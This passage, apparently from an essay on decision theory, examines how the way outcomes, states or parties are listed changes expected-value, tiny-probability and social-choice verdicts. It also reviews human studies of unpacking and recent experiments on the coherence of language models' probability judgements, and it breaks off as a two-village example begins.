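Skipping no longer dominates, and Savage's formula now recommends the service. Jeffrey's formula gives 85.5 and 55 on both lists. Bradley and Stefánsson call this property *partition invariance*. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Its desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given the act. The two-line proof still works with those conditional probabilities in place of the plain ones, so it doesn't matter whether the states depend on the act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, similarly contrasts Savage's framework, which is often paired with beliefs about external states only, with Jeffrey's, which has a single space of propositions.

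Partition invariance guarantees a consistent answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Suppose that servicing does nothing for a pump, but the manufacturer of the most reliable pumps also supplies control software that tends to order services. An agent about to order a service then has evidence that its pump is reliable. The probability of failure could still be 5% given a service and 50% without one, and Jeffrey's formula would still favour a service that only wastes money. Causal decision theorists therefore object to the formula and want the weights to reflect what an act would cause. In this version of the case, the dominance argument for skipping the service is sound.

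### The gamble inside an outcome

Savage's formula also depends on the list of outcomes. He wanted a consequence to include anything the person could be concerned about. He admitted that in the ideal version "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life", namely how to live (quoted in Modica 1991, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*). Everyday choices take place in what Savage called small worlds, which ignore some of the distinctions between states.

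An outcome that ignores a distinction may look definite, but it is a gamble. For example, "a year on a seaworthy boat" covers both calm and rough seasons. The boat example gave the right answer because 200 was the correct average, but a single average is not always enough. A farmer might value a prize of £10,000 at 30 units in a dry year, when the crop fails, and at 10 in a wet year. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, the farmer enters the prize at its average value of 20.

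| | Value in the small world | Value once the harvest is included |
|---|---|---|
| Bet that pays £10,000 in a dry year | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.5 × 30 = **15** |
| Bet that pays £10,000 in a wet year | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| A certain payment worth 12 on average | **12** | 12 |

The small-world calculation favours the certain payment, although the dry-year bet is better. The figure of 20 applies to a prize that arrives regardless of the weather but not to either bet, because the weather determines both whether a bet wins and how much the money matters. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) states more generally that Savage's axioms do not imply that an agent should maximize expected utility within a small world unless the gambles in different small worlds are probabilistically independent.

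Savage tried to define when a small world is good enough, but he said no one could carry out his test "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world.

Modica builds the doubt into the theory. His agent suspects that its list is incomplete, so it does not treat an act that seems to guarantee an outcome as equal to that outcome. The agent moves the act's value towards a neutral level, and a number between 0 and 1 measures how far it trusts its own model. With a neutral level of 50 and a trust of 0.8, an act that seems to guarantee 90 is worth 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82, and one that seems to guarantee 20 is worth 26. This is a reasonable way to express general caution, but it would not help the farmer, who needs to know which bet the omission affects.

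In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) instead makes a weaker claim for expected-utility analysis. He regards a small world as something the analyst constructs, and the analysis as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of pure chance. The analogy may be good or poor. It is poor for the farmer because, unlike the farmer's payoffs, a gambler's winnings are worth the same whichever number comes up.

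### When two outcomes count as one

Ann and Bob need the same kidney equally badly and have equal rights to treatment. Many people would rather let a fair coin decide than simply give the kidney to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond described a problem of this kind in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson write the preference as two inequalities, with *u* for the value of an outcome:

*u*(Ann gets it) < 0.5 × *u*(Ann gets it) + 0.5 × *u*(Bob gets it)

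*u*(Bob gets it) < 0.5 × *u*(Ann gets it) + 0.5 × *u*(Bob gets it)

They can't both be true, because the average of two numbers is never larger than both of them. A hospital that lists only these two outcomes and maximizes expected value can never prefer the coin, and it would refuse to toss it if tossing had any downside.

Broome avoids the problem by distinguishing more outcomes. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) cites his test for when this is allowed, which is that the outcomes must differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. If Bob dies after losing a fair toss, he at least had a chance, and it is rational to care about that. So "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney by decree" count as different outcomes. If the first is worth 10 and the second 8, and likewise for Bob, the toss has an expected value of 10 and each decree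 has an expected value of 8.

The invariance proof shows why expected value needs this split. The right value for "Ann gets the kidney" is an average over the ways she might get it. Because the choice between tossing a coin and decreeing determines how she gets it, no single number is right for both acts.

The same treatment works for the *Allais paradox*. A ticket numbered from 1 to 100 is drawn at random, and people choose first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4.

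| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. But L1 and L2 have the same last column, as do L3 and L4, and without that column L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. Expected value therefore can't favour both L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, whatever the sums of money are worth.

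If each £100 is worth one unit, the expected values are 24.09 for L1, 24 for L2, 8.25 for L3 and 8.16 for L4. If winning nothing after turning down a certain £2,400 causes regret, it is a different outcome from simply winning nothing. Giving that outcome a value of −10 lowers L1 to 23.99, just below L2, and doesn't change the others. The usual choices, L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, then maximize expected value.

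Dividing outcomes more finely can justify other patterns of choice just as easily. A hospital might pay to swap one fair coin for another and then pay to swap back. If a defender listed "the kidney goes to whoever wins with the coin most recently swapped in" as a separate and better outcome, the hospital would also be maximizing expected value. Thoma illustrated this objection with circular preferences.

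Broome's principle rules out the coin-swapper's list of outcomes, because nobody has a rational ground for caring which of two fair coins decides. But the principle relies on a judgement about which preferences are rational, and the formal theory was supposed to help us make such judgements. People who disagree about whether a fair chance has value will list different outcomes, and expected value can't determine which list is right. Kosonen discusses a rule that avoids the judgement by treating outcomes as different whenever the agent in fact prefers one to the other, but this rule allows the coin-swapper's list.

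The longer list of outcomes also creates a technical problem in Savage's framework, where any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. One such act assigns "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" to both heads and tails. But if Ann gets the kidney however the coin lands, the toss was not a fair way to choose between her and Bob. The agent must therefore rank acts that nobody could perform.

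Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to change the theory. They let the agent also value counterfactual propositions, such as "Bob would have received the kidney if the coin had landed tails", and then apply Jeffrey's formula. Under the revised theory, the hospital that prefers the toss is maximizing desirability.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject an argument that the economist Paul Samuelson gave in 1952. If a coin lands heads, it has not landed tails, so Samuelson saw no reason why the prize on tails should affect how someone ranks the prizes on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this conflates two ideas. The first is that only what actually happens matters. The second is *separability*, which lets an agent compare two options by looking only at the states where they differ. Either can hold without the other, and Savage's expected utility theory requires both. Diamond's case gives a good reason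 to doubt the first idea, since what could have happened to Bob is what makes the toss fair. But the worry about emptiness applies here too, because someone could value a counterfactual about which coin the hospital might have used.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Some decision rules are designed to depart from expected value. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days of life in return for a small sum of money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, paying has the higher expected value. One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century. Kosonen reports proposed cut-offs of 1 in 10,000 from the naturalist Buffon, 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet, and about 1 in 2 quadrillion from the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton.

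In its simplest form, the rule drops every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then maximizes expected value. Suppose a lottery has a million outcomes, each with a probability of 1 in a million, and the cut-off is 1 in 100,000. The agent ignores every outcome. If it sorts the outcomes into 10,000 groups of a hundred, each group has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the agent ignores none of them. The invariance proof doesn't apply here because it required the parts together to count for as much as the whole, and the hundred outcomes in a group count for zero when they are listed separately.

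The choice of grouping matters in serious cases. According to a *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future, a very specific risk, such as an asteroid on 4 January 2055, can fall below the cut-off, while a broad one, such as extinction from a pandemic this century, can be above it. The rule does not determine how specific the description should be.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) shows that choosing one privileged list of outcomes would not be enough. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile. Each has an absolute duty not to kill civilians, but may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's stray missile would hit a building with 100 people in it, while Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 and 101 people, at 0.2% each. Boris must not fire because his risk is above the cut-off,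 but Doris may fire because both of hers are below it. The verdicts differ even though the risks are practically the same and each commander has used the natural list for the situation.

Lowering the cut-off as the list of outcomes gets longer creates another problem, which Barrington illustrates with a third commander, Morris. His missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray, so he may fire. If Morris will also win one of a thousand different prizes when the test succeeds, each successful outcome has a probability of about 0.1%, and the agent would ignore them all unless the cut-off fell. But a cut-off low enough to include them also includes the stray missile, so the rule forbids the test even though the prizes only made firing more attractive.

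Kosonen considers merging outcomes of equal value instead. This deals with duplicates, but the agent would still ignore a million improbable outcomes with slightly different values. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give the example of a 50% chance of ten years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so an agent that listed the ways separately would assign the offer no value.

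Even with an agreed list, dropping outcomes causes trouble. Barrington describes a doctor choosing between a vaccine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient and another with a chance of one in 100 million. If the cut-off is 1 in 500,000, the doctor has no reason to prefer the safer one. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties would fix that case. Kosonen shows that it leaves a worse one, with a cut-off of 3%:

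| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B is never worse than A and is better in state 2. The chance of $100 is 1% under A and 2% under B, so the agent ignores that outcome in both. Without it, A has a 50% chance of $10 out of the remaining 99%, which is worth about $5.05. B has a 49% chance of $10 out of the remaining 98%, which is worth exactly $5. The values aren't tied, and the agent picks A because improving state 2 moved it into an outcome that the agent ignores.

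Ignoring improbable states instead of outcomes avoids this result, but then the agent has to decide how to divide the states. Kosonen considers merging states in which the available options give the same results. In one example, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores only probabilities below 2%.

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
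| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

- Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which counts. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10, so A wins.
- Between B and C, number 1 stands alone at 1% and drops out. B wins by $10 to $1.
- Between A and C, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and both drop out. C wins by $1 to nothing.

The preferences form a cycle. If the agent divides the states once for all three options, the cycle disappears and B ranks first. But adding C to the menu then reverses the ranking of A and B, which violates the expansion consistency that Gustafsson's theorem requires.

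### Discounting the tails

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, *tail discounting*, in which the agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the upper tail if the probability of getting it or something better is below the cut-off, and in the lower tail if the probability of getting it or something worse is below the cut-off. The agent maximizes expected value over the outcomes between the tails and uses the tails only to break ties. A more exact version removes the same amount of probability from each end, including only part of an outcome's probability where necessary.

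In the lottery with a million outcomes, the agent now ignores about ten at each end. Doris's two buildings are now counted together, and the 0.4% chance of killing 99 people or more is above the cut-off, so she may not fire. Morris may fire with or without the prizes. Duplicates make no difference, because splitting an outcome into several entries doesn't change the chance of doing at least as well as that outcome.

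Grouping unequal outcomes can still change the answer. Suppose one of the million outcomes is worth a trillion and the agent groups it with 99 ordinary ones under "large prize". The group has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an average value of at least ten billion, so it adds at least a million to the option's value. Listed separately, the trillion-value outcome lies in the tail and adds nothing. A correct average is enough to calculate expected value, but tail discounting, like maximin, also depends on the individual outcomes within the group.

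The rule also has problems that no choice of list would remove. It violates the independence axiom, which Sinn used in his defence of the Laplace rule. Kosonen gives an example with a cut-off of 1%. Getting nothing for certain is clearly better than an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1 million, and tail discounting ranks it higher. Now suppose there is a 2% chance of facing one of these two prospects and a 98% chance of receiving $1. If the prospect is the gamble, the overall chance of losing $1 million is 1%, so the agent trims that outcome away and values the package at $1. If the prospect is nothing for certain, trimming 1% from each end leaves a package worth about $0.99. The agent therefore prefers the package containing the gamble, however large the possible loss.

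A trader can exploit this. The agent holds the package with the gamble and knows that, if the 2% event occurs, the trader will offer to replace the gamble with nothing. The agent would accept, because the possible loss would then have a probability of 50%. It foresees this, so it knows that its package amounts to the less attractive one, and it pays a small fee for a version without the later offer. It could have had the same prospects for free by refusing that offer. The agent could resolve in advance to refuse, but Kosonen finds this no better, since keeping the resolution would mean choosing a 50% chance of losing $1 million over losing nothing.

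Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if a slight fall in a prize's probability can outweigh any increase in its size. Tail discounting is an extreme case. With a cut-off of 1%, it ranks a 1.1% chance of saving one life above a 0.9% chance of saving a billion. Timid theories also make a choice depend on events that the choice can't affect. Under tail discounting, whether an outcome lies in the tail depends on everything else that might happen. According to Kosonen, this implies that someone who already has a fair chance of an equally vast reward from another source should pay Pascal's mugger after all.

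Going back to plain expected value creates its own problem if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who offers a dying person a series of trades, starting from one certain year of happy life. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Every trade raises the expected number of years, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting any is below one in 10²¹. They prove that every theory must be timid, give up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous, or reject transitivity.

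An agent can refuse the mugger and still get the same answer from every list of outcomes if it puts an upper limit on value and maximizes expected value. The invariance proof holds for any values, including capped ones. But capping value is also a form of timidity. If the cap applies to the value of the whole world and enough good things have already happened in distant galaxies, the agent would have to regard rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty as a trivial improvement.

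## How the list of possibilities shifts the judgements of people and language models

An expected-value agent gives the same answer for every list of possibilities only if its probabilities for the parts of a state add up to its probability for the whole. Suppose a household can pay £230 to insure against £1,000 of storm damage. Insurance is the better choice if the chance of damage is above 23%. If the household puts that chance at 20% when it thinks about damage in general, but its estimates for flood damage and other damage add up to 26%, it will buy insurance only when the list separates the two kinds of damage. The error is in the household's probabilities, since it applied the expected-value formula correctly both times.

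### What people do when an event is unpacked

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked car mechanics to estimate how likely different parts were to be the reason a car failed to start. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) reports that the mechanics' estimate for a part depended on whether the list named its subcomponents. The mechanics certainly knew of all these faults, but they seem to have overlooked some when the list left them out.

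Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *support theory* (1994) explains such results by supposing that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, *s*, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Psychologists call replacing a description with a list of its parts *unpacking*. Unpacking tends to increase the support people see for the description, because the parts remind them of possibilities or make those possibilities more vivid.

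The theory predicts that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 100%, because both judgements use the same two supports. When someone judges three or more possibilities separately, the total should exceed 100%. Suppose each of three possibilities has a support of 1, but the description "one of the other two" has a support of only 1.5. Each possibility then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40%, for a total of 120%.

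Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, review experiments in which unpacking an event, or listing its parts, changed how likely people judged it to be. People judged death by homicide less likely than death by homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. But when experimenters unpacked an event into an unlikely part and a remainder, people judged it less likely than before.

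Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) changed the list without naming any new possibility. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and the second suggests seven. Dividing the probability equally would give Sunday 1/2 under the first wording and 1/7 under the second. The median answer was higher for the first wording. Forgetting can't explain this, since everyone knows the days of the week. Fox and Rottenstreich argue that judgements drift towards equal shares among the possibilities the question brings to mind.

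Knowledge of the subject weakens the drift. Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) asked business students at Duke University to assign probabilities to salary ranges for recent graduates of their own programme and of Harvard Law School, and varied how finely they divided the ranges. The division strongly affected the students' answers about Harvard but had much less effect on their answers about Duke.

A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a judgement is a weighted average of an equal share and the probability that the evidence supports, and the evidence gives the top salary range a 20% chance. On a list of four ranges, the top range's equal share is 25%. Dividing it into three makes six ranges, and its three parts have a combined share of 50%. If a student gives equal shares half the weight, their judgement rises from 22.5% to 35%. If they give equal shares a tenth of the weight,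 it rises from 20.5% to 23%.

### A weight for every listed event

Ahn and Ergin, who are economists, turned these findings into a theory of choice. In their model, a person attaches a weight *ν*(*E*) to each event *E*. When the list contains the events *E₁* to *Eₙ*, the person's probability for *Eᵢ* is

P(*Eᵢ*) = *ν*(*Eᵢ*) / (*ν*(*E₁*) + … + *ν*(*Eₙ*)).

The person then maximizes expected value with those probabilities. If the weight of an event always equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the model is ordinary expected value and the list makes no difference. If every listed event has the same weight, the model is the Laplace rule. People seem to fall between these extremes.

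The household's insurance decision shows how a choice can reverse. Suppose "damage" has a weight of 1 and "no damage" a weight of 4, and that dividing either in two gives each half 0.7 of the original weight.

| Events on the list | Weights | Judged chance of damage | Expected loss without insurance | Choice at a price of £230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage; no damage | 1; 4 | 20% | £200 | Go without |
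| Flood damage; other damage; no damage | 0.7; 0.7; 4 | 25.9% | £259 | Insure |
| Damage; dry winter without damage; wet winter without damage | 1; 2.8; 2.8 | 15.2% | £152 | Go without |

Listing the kinds of damage should help an insurer sell the policy, while listing the kinds of winter without damage should help someone selling a rival product. In a similar example, Ahn and Ergin compare a health plan that covers "surgery" with one that covers "laminotomy" and "other surgeries" on the same terms. A customer who had never thought about laminotomies might pay more for the second. They also regard D'Alembert's answer about the two coin tosses, which Sinn defended, as a mistake in how D'Alembert framed the states.

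The model also makes a testable prediction that splitting one event changes the probabilities of all the others but not the odds between two events that stay whole, because their weights stay the same.

Testing people on several lists is awkward because they can't forget a possibility once they have read about it. Ahn and Ergin therefore consider a version of the model in which a person's list can only become finer. A language model that starts a new session has no memory of the previous one, so an experimenter can present the coarse and fine lists in any order.

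### Do a language model's probabilities add up?

Early tests of language models found errors like those people make. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half on English weather and half on politics. One of their checks in effect tested whether splitting an event changes its total probability. "*A* or *B*" consists of two parts that don't overlap, "*A*" and "*B* without *A*", so the probabilities of the parts should add up to that of the whole. On checks of this kind, the models' probabilities for the parts tended to add up to more than the probability of the whole, although the larger models made smaller errors.

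Zhu and Griffiths think the models answer as if each probability were pulled towards one half. Suppose an event with a probability of 40% is split into two parts with probabilities of 20% each, and every answer is 0.8 times the true probability plus 0.1. The model then gives each part 26% and the whole event 42%, so the parts add up to 52%, which is 10 points more than the whole. One half is also the probability each possibility gets when probability is divided equally between an event happening and not happening.

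These models are now old, and newer ones show a less uniform pattern. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two predictions of support theory on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a statement might support a hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. The researchers asked about each label separately. They also described the alternatives to a label both as "not *X*" and as "either *Y* or *Z*".

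| | Support theory | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three separately judged probabilities | Above 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Effect of naming *Y* and *Z* instead of "not *X*" | Higher probability | Lower by 0.05 | Lower by 0.06 |

Jev's sum exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items, so an agent that added up its answers about separate risks would usually overstate the total. The Qwen figures come from the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word. By that measure, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When Li and colleagues instead had the model write its probabilities for those pairs, it leaned slightly towards accepting both. An agent built on Qwen could err in either direction, depending on how its designers obtain the probabilities.

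Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, found a related gap between calculating a probability and using it. They gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics that imply a health worker has a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. On a multiple-choice question, the model picked the correct figure for anxiety with near certainty. But when it continued a conversation about the same worker, it favoured anxiety as the diagnosis, giving the false reason that anxiety was the most common condition.

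*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent can be offered one. The researchers divided a stock's next daily return into four ranges and, in separate sessions, asked the models for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be built from them. In a particularly bad case, the model gave the two middle ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the return falling in either one. People tend to err in the opposite direction, giving the parts a higher total than the whole.

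Their measure of incoherence is the profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. It also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the furthest that any one probability moves. GPT-OSS-120B did best, with an average of 0.2 percentage points, and Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, at about 20.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one question instead of in separate sessions, its incoherence fell almost to the level of rounding error. In separate sessions, the model could not check its answers against one another. Telling it to start from past frequencies made its answers less coherent.

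### Adding an option to the list

These checks compare answers to different questions. Other researchers have kept the question fixed and lengthened the list of answers, which is closer to what Fox and Clemen did. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) registered their tests in advance and made about 300,000 calls to Jev, asking the model to sort texts, such as bank customers' messages, by topic. They began with a list of two topics, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and then added a third.

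In one condition the third option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. This is a nearly pure duplicating split, because it adds no new possibility. The table gives average probabilities for 547 texts that Jev had been somewhat unsure about.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer, original wording | Wrong answer, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| After the addition | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
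| Prediction if the paraphrase gets a full weight of its own | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Prediction if the two wordings share the old probability equally | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

The right answer lost only 1.6 points, so on average Jev came close to split invariance. But dividing the wrong answer's probability can still change the choice of an agent that picks the highest-scoring option. The top choice changed for 15% of all the banking messages when the researchers added a paraphrase, compared with 5% to 6% when they added other options.

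They ran the same test on Kev-4B, a model that scores each option on its own and divides each score by the total. This calculation is Ahn and Ergin's formula, and the model behaved as the formula predicts. The odds between the two original options hardly changed, but the paraphrase took probability from the right answer almost as a separate possibility would.

Jev's odds changed even when the extra option was an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. After allowing for random variation between calls, the odds typically rose or fell by a factor of about 1.2. When the researchers added unrelated labels to bring the list to 255 options, the factor rose to about 2.8, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important", which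 had almost no probability, might lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise "not very important" from 7% to 15%. The odds between them would fall from 12 to 5, although Ahn and Ergin's formula implies they should stay at 12.

People drift towards giving every listed option an equal share of the probability, but the evidence here does not show that models do. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) tested Laya, a small open model that returns a probability for every option. Each time they doubled the number of options, the odds of the right answer over a given rival rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 8. A drift towards equal shares would have brought those odds closer to 1. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models put more and more of their probability on the options near the top as the list grew. Some developers expect equal shares, and the instructions for a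 forecasting model in *AlphaBet* (2026) warn it against "a reflexive uniform split" on multiple-choice questions, but such a warning is not evidence of how often the error occurs.

None of these experiments repeats Fox and Clemen's design on a language model, which would mean dividing one range on an exhaustive list into distinct parts and measuring how much the probabilities of the other ranges fall. The paraphrase test comes closest, but a paraphrase is easy to recognize as a duplicate, whereas "flood damage" and "other damage" are different events. Jev's good result on the paraphrase test may therefore not hold for divisions into distinct parts.

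### Judged in company

The lists so far contained competing answers to one question. Companies also give language models lists of unrelated items in a single prompt, which saves the cost of repeating the instructions. The verdict on each item should not depend on the others. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether it does in *Judged in Company*, using three tasks of 2,000 items each: judging whether social-media comments were harmful, marking short answers by school pupils and rating reviews from one to five stars.

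Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and then in random batches of 25. The researchers shuffled the items into new batches and counted how many decisions changed, such as whether a pupil's answer was correct. Some decisions change after any alteration to a prompt, so the researchers also measured the effect of renaming the items' labels, rewording the instructions and generating the responses one prompt at a time. They repeated the main comparison on the harm and marking tasks with four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

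| | Decisions changed by new batches | Excess over the largest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and marking, 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| Harm and marking, 14–32 billion parameters | 5.9–14.6% | 4.2–9.1 points |
| Star ratings, 4–9 billion parameters | 2.9–3.9% | 1.4–2.0 points |

In one case, Qwen3-4B marked a pupil's answer correct with 97% probability when given the answer alone. It then marked the same answer partly correct in two batches and correct in a third, each time with high confidence. The effect was small for star ratings, where the models were rarely uncertain. Xie and Alanwar didn't test a proprietary model this way, so the figures for the largest commercial systems could be quite different.

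Ordinary accuracy checks would miss most of this, because batching hardly changed how well the five smaller models' scores separated harmful comments from harmless ones, or correct answers from incorrect ones. If two sets of batches each give errors on 30% of items, and 20% of items are errors in both, then 30 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 20% of the decisions differ between them. The batch can therefore determine whether a person's comment is removed or their answer fails, even when the error rates are equal.

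To find out how the other items influence a model's decisions, the researchers edited the models' responses partway through. Replacing the verdicts a model had already written with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the next decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. So a model responds both to the other items in the prompt and to its own earlier judgements.

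Most of the variation came from the order of the items and each item's position. Taking a majority vote over nine orders of each batch still left 52% to 60% of the changes between batches, partly because reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it. After a majority vote over fifteen different batches, 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions still differed from those the models made on items alone. Where the two differed, the batch majority agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so batching didn't always make decisions worse.

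Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt for ambiguous cases, whereas Andrews and Sarkar found that a single question about all 14 events improved coherence. Those events were logically related, so a model had reason to adjust each probability based on the others, but one pupil's answer is no evidence about how to mark another's. Sharing a request also doesn't always cause interference. When Rajput and colleagues sent Jev up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions along with the original one, the average probability Jev gave to the right answer changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

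### More estimates, more structure

Asking a separate yes/no question about every option also made Jev's scores independent of the list, but the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the answer chosen from the ordinary list. Comparing the options evidently helps the model, so asking about each one separately removes useful information along with the list's unwanted influence.

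Averaging several estimates can improve people's judgements, so another idea is to do the same with a model's estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared prompts that asked for several candidate estimates with prompts that also asked for a weight for each. Requesting weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on probability problems with a known answer and by 2.05 points on problems that presented the same facts in different ways. It also widened the gap between answers to those different presentations by 3.88 points. Using the weights to average estimates that a model had already produced made almost no difference, so the extra error came from asking for the weights.

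Repeating the question doesn't help much either. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from GPT-OSS-120B and found only modest gains, since 95% of its answers were the same every time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that taking more samples reduced calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy) but increased the inconsistencies between equivalent questions. Averaging doesn't remove these inconsistencies because they are mostly systematic rather than random.

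Jhang had more success with problems that had exactly three possible answers. Jhang had a model estimate all three probabilities together, then rescaled the estimates to add up to 100%. This reduced the error in the rescaled probabilities, though Jhang could not confirm that the model chose the right answer more often. Rescaling alone can't prevent a reversal like the household's, because the probabilities on each of the household's three lists already added up to 100% and rescaling would leave them unchanged. It is the same step as dividing by the total in Ahn and Ergin's formula.

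## Who is worst off: persons or groups

A list of parties raises many of the same problems as a list of possible states, and some of the proofs carry over directly. Maskin reinterpreted states as individuals and acts as options for society, and the conditions on a good rule carried over as well.

| Choice without probabilities | Choice for a society |
|---|---|
| Symmetry: the labels of the states make no difference | Anonymity: the names of the individuals make no difference |
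| Strong dominance: an act that is never worse and sometimes better is preferred | Strong Pareto: an option that is worse for nobody and better for somebody is preferred |
| States in which all the acts do equally well can be ignored | Individuals who do equally well under all the options can be ignored |

Maskin borrowed the social theorem from the economists d'Aspremont and Gevers. It concerns rules that compare levels of welfare but not the sizes of gains and losses. If such a rule meets the three conditions on the right, and its ranking of any two options depends only on those two, it must be either leximin or the opposite rule, which starts with the best-off person instead of the worst-off.

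When applied to parties, the Laplace rule adds up welfare and gives each listed party equal weight, so splitting a party has the same effects as splitting a state. Listing a party more than once can reverse how leximin and the sum rank options, but not how maximin ranks them.

### When the duplicate is a person

Maskin gave no social counterpart for column duplication, the condition that adding a copy of a state changes nothing. In his translation, it would mean that two people who fare equally well under every option count as one person, which is much harder to accept than the original condition.

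The three options in Gustafsson's impossibility proof, (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), show the difference. Suppose the numbers in each option now belong to Ann, Bob and Carol, in that order.

1. By anonymity, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) are equally good, because Ann and Carol have only exchanged places.
2. By strong Pareto, (2, 2, 1) is better than (2, 1, 1), because Bob gains and nobody loses.
3. So (1, 2, 2) is better than (2, 1, 1).

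It is better to give an extra unit to two people than to one. Split invariance conflicts with this. If only Ann and Bob are on the list, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good. If Carol is added as a copy of Bob, these become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and split invariance requires that they still be equally good. It was unclear which of Gustafsson's conditions an agent should give up in the case of states, but in the case of people split invariance is the obvious one, because Carol has a claim of her own. Dividing Bob's district into two creates no new claimant, however, so the condition remains reasonable for parties that are only administrative units.

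### Two villages under four rules

A hypothetical charity must choose between two grant schemes, P and Q, for a hill village and a coastal village. Under P, average welfare per household is 4 in the hill village and 7 in the coastal village. Under Q, it is 6 and 4, respectively. The table shows what each rule recommends as the list of parties changes.

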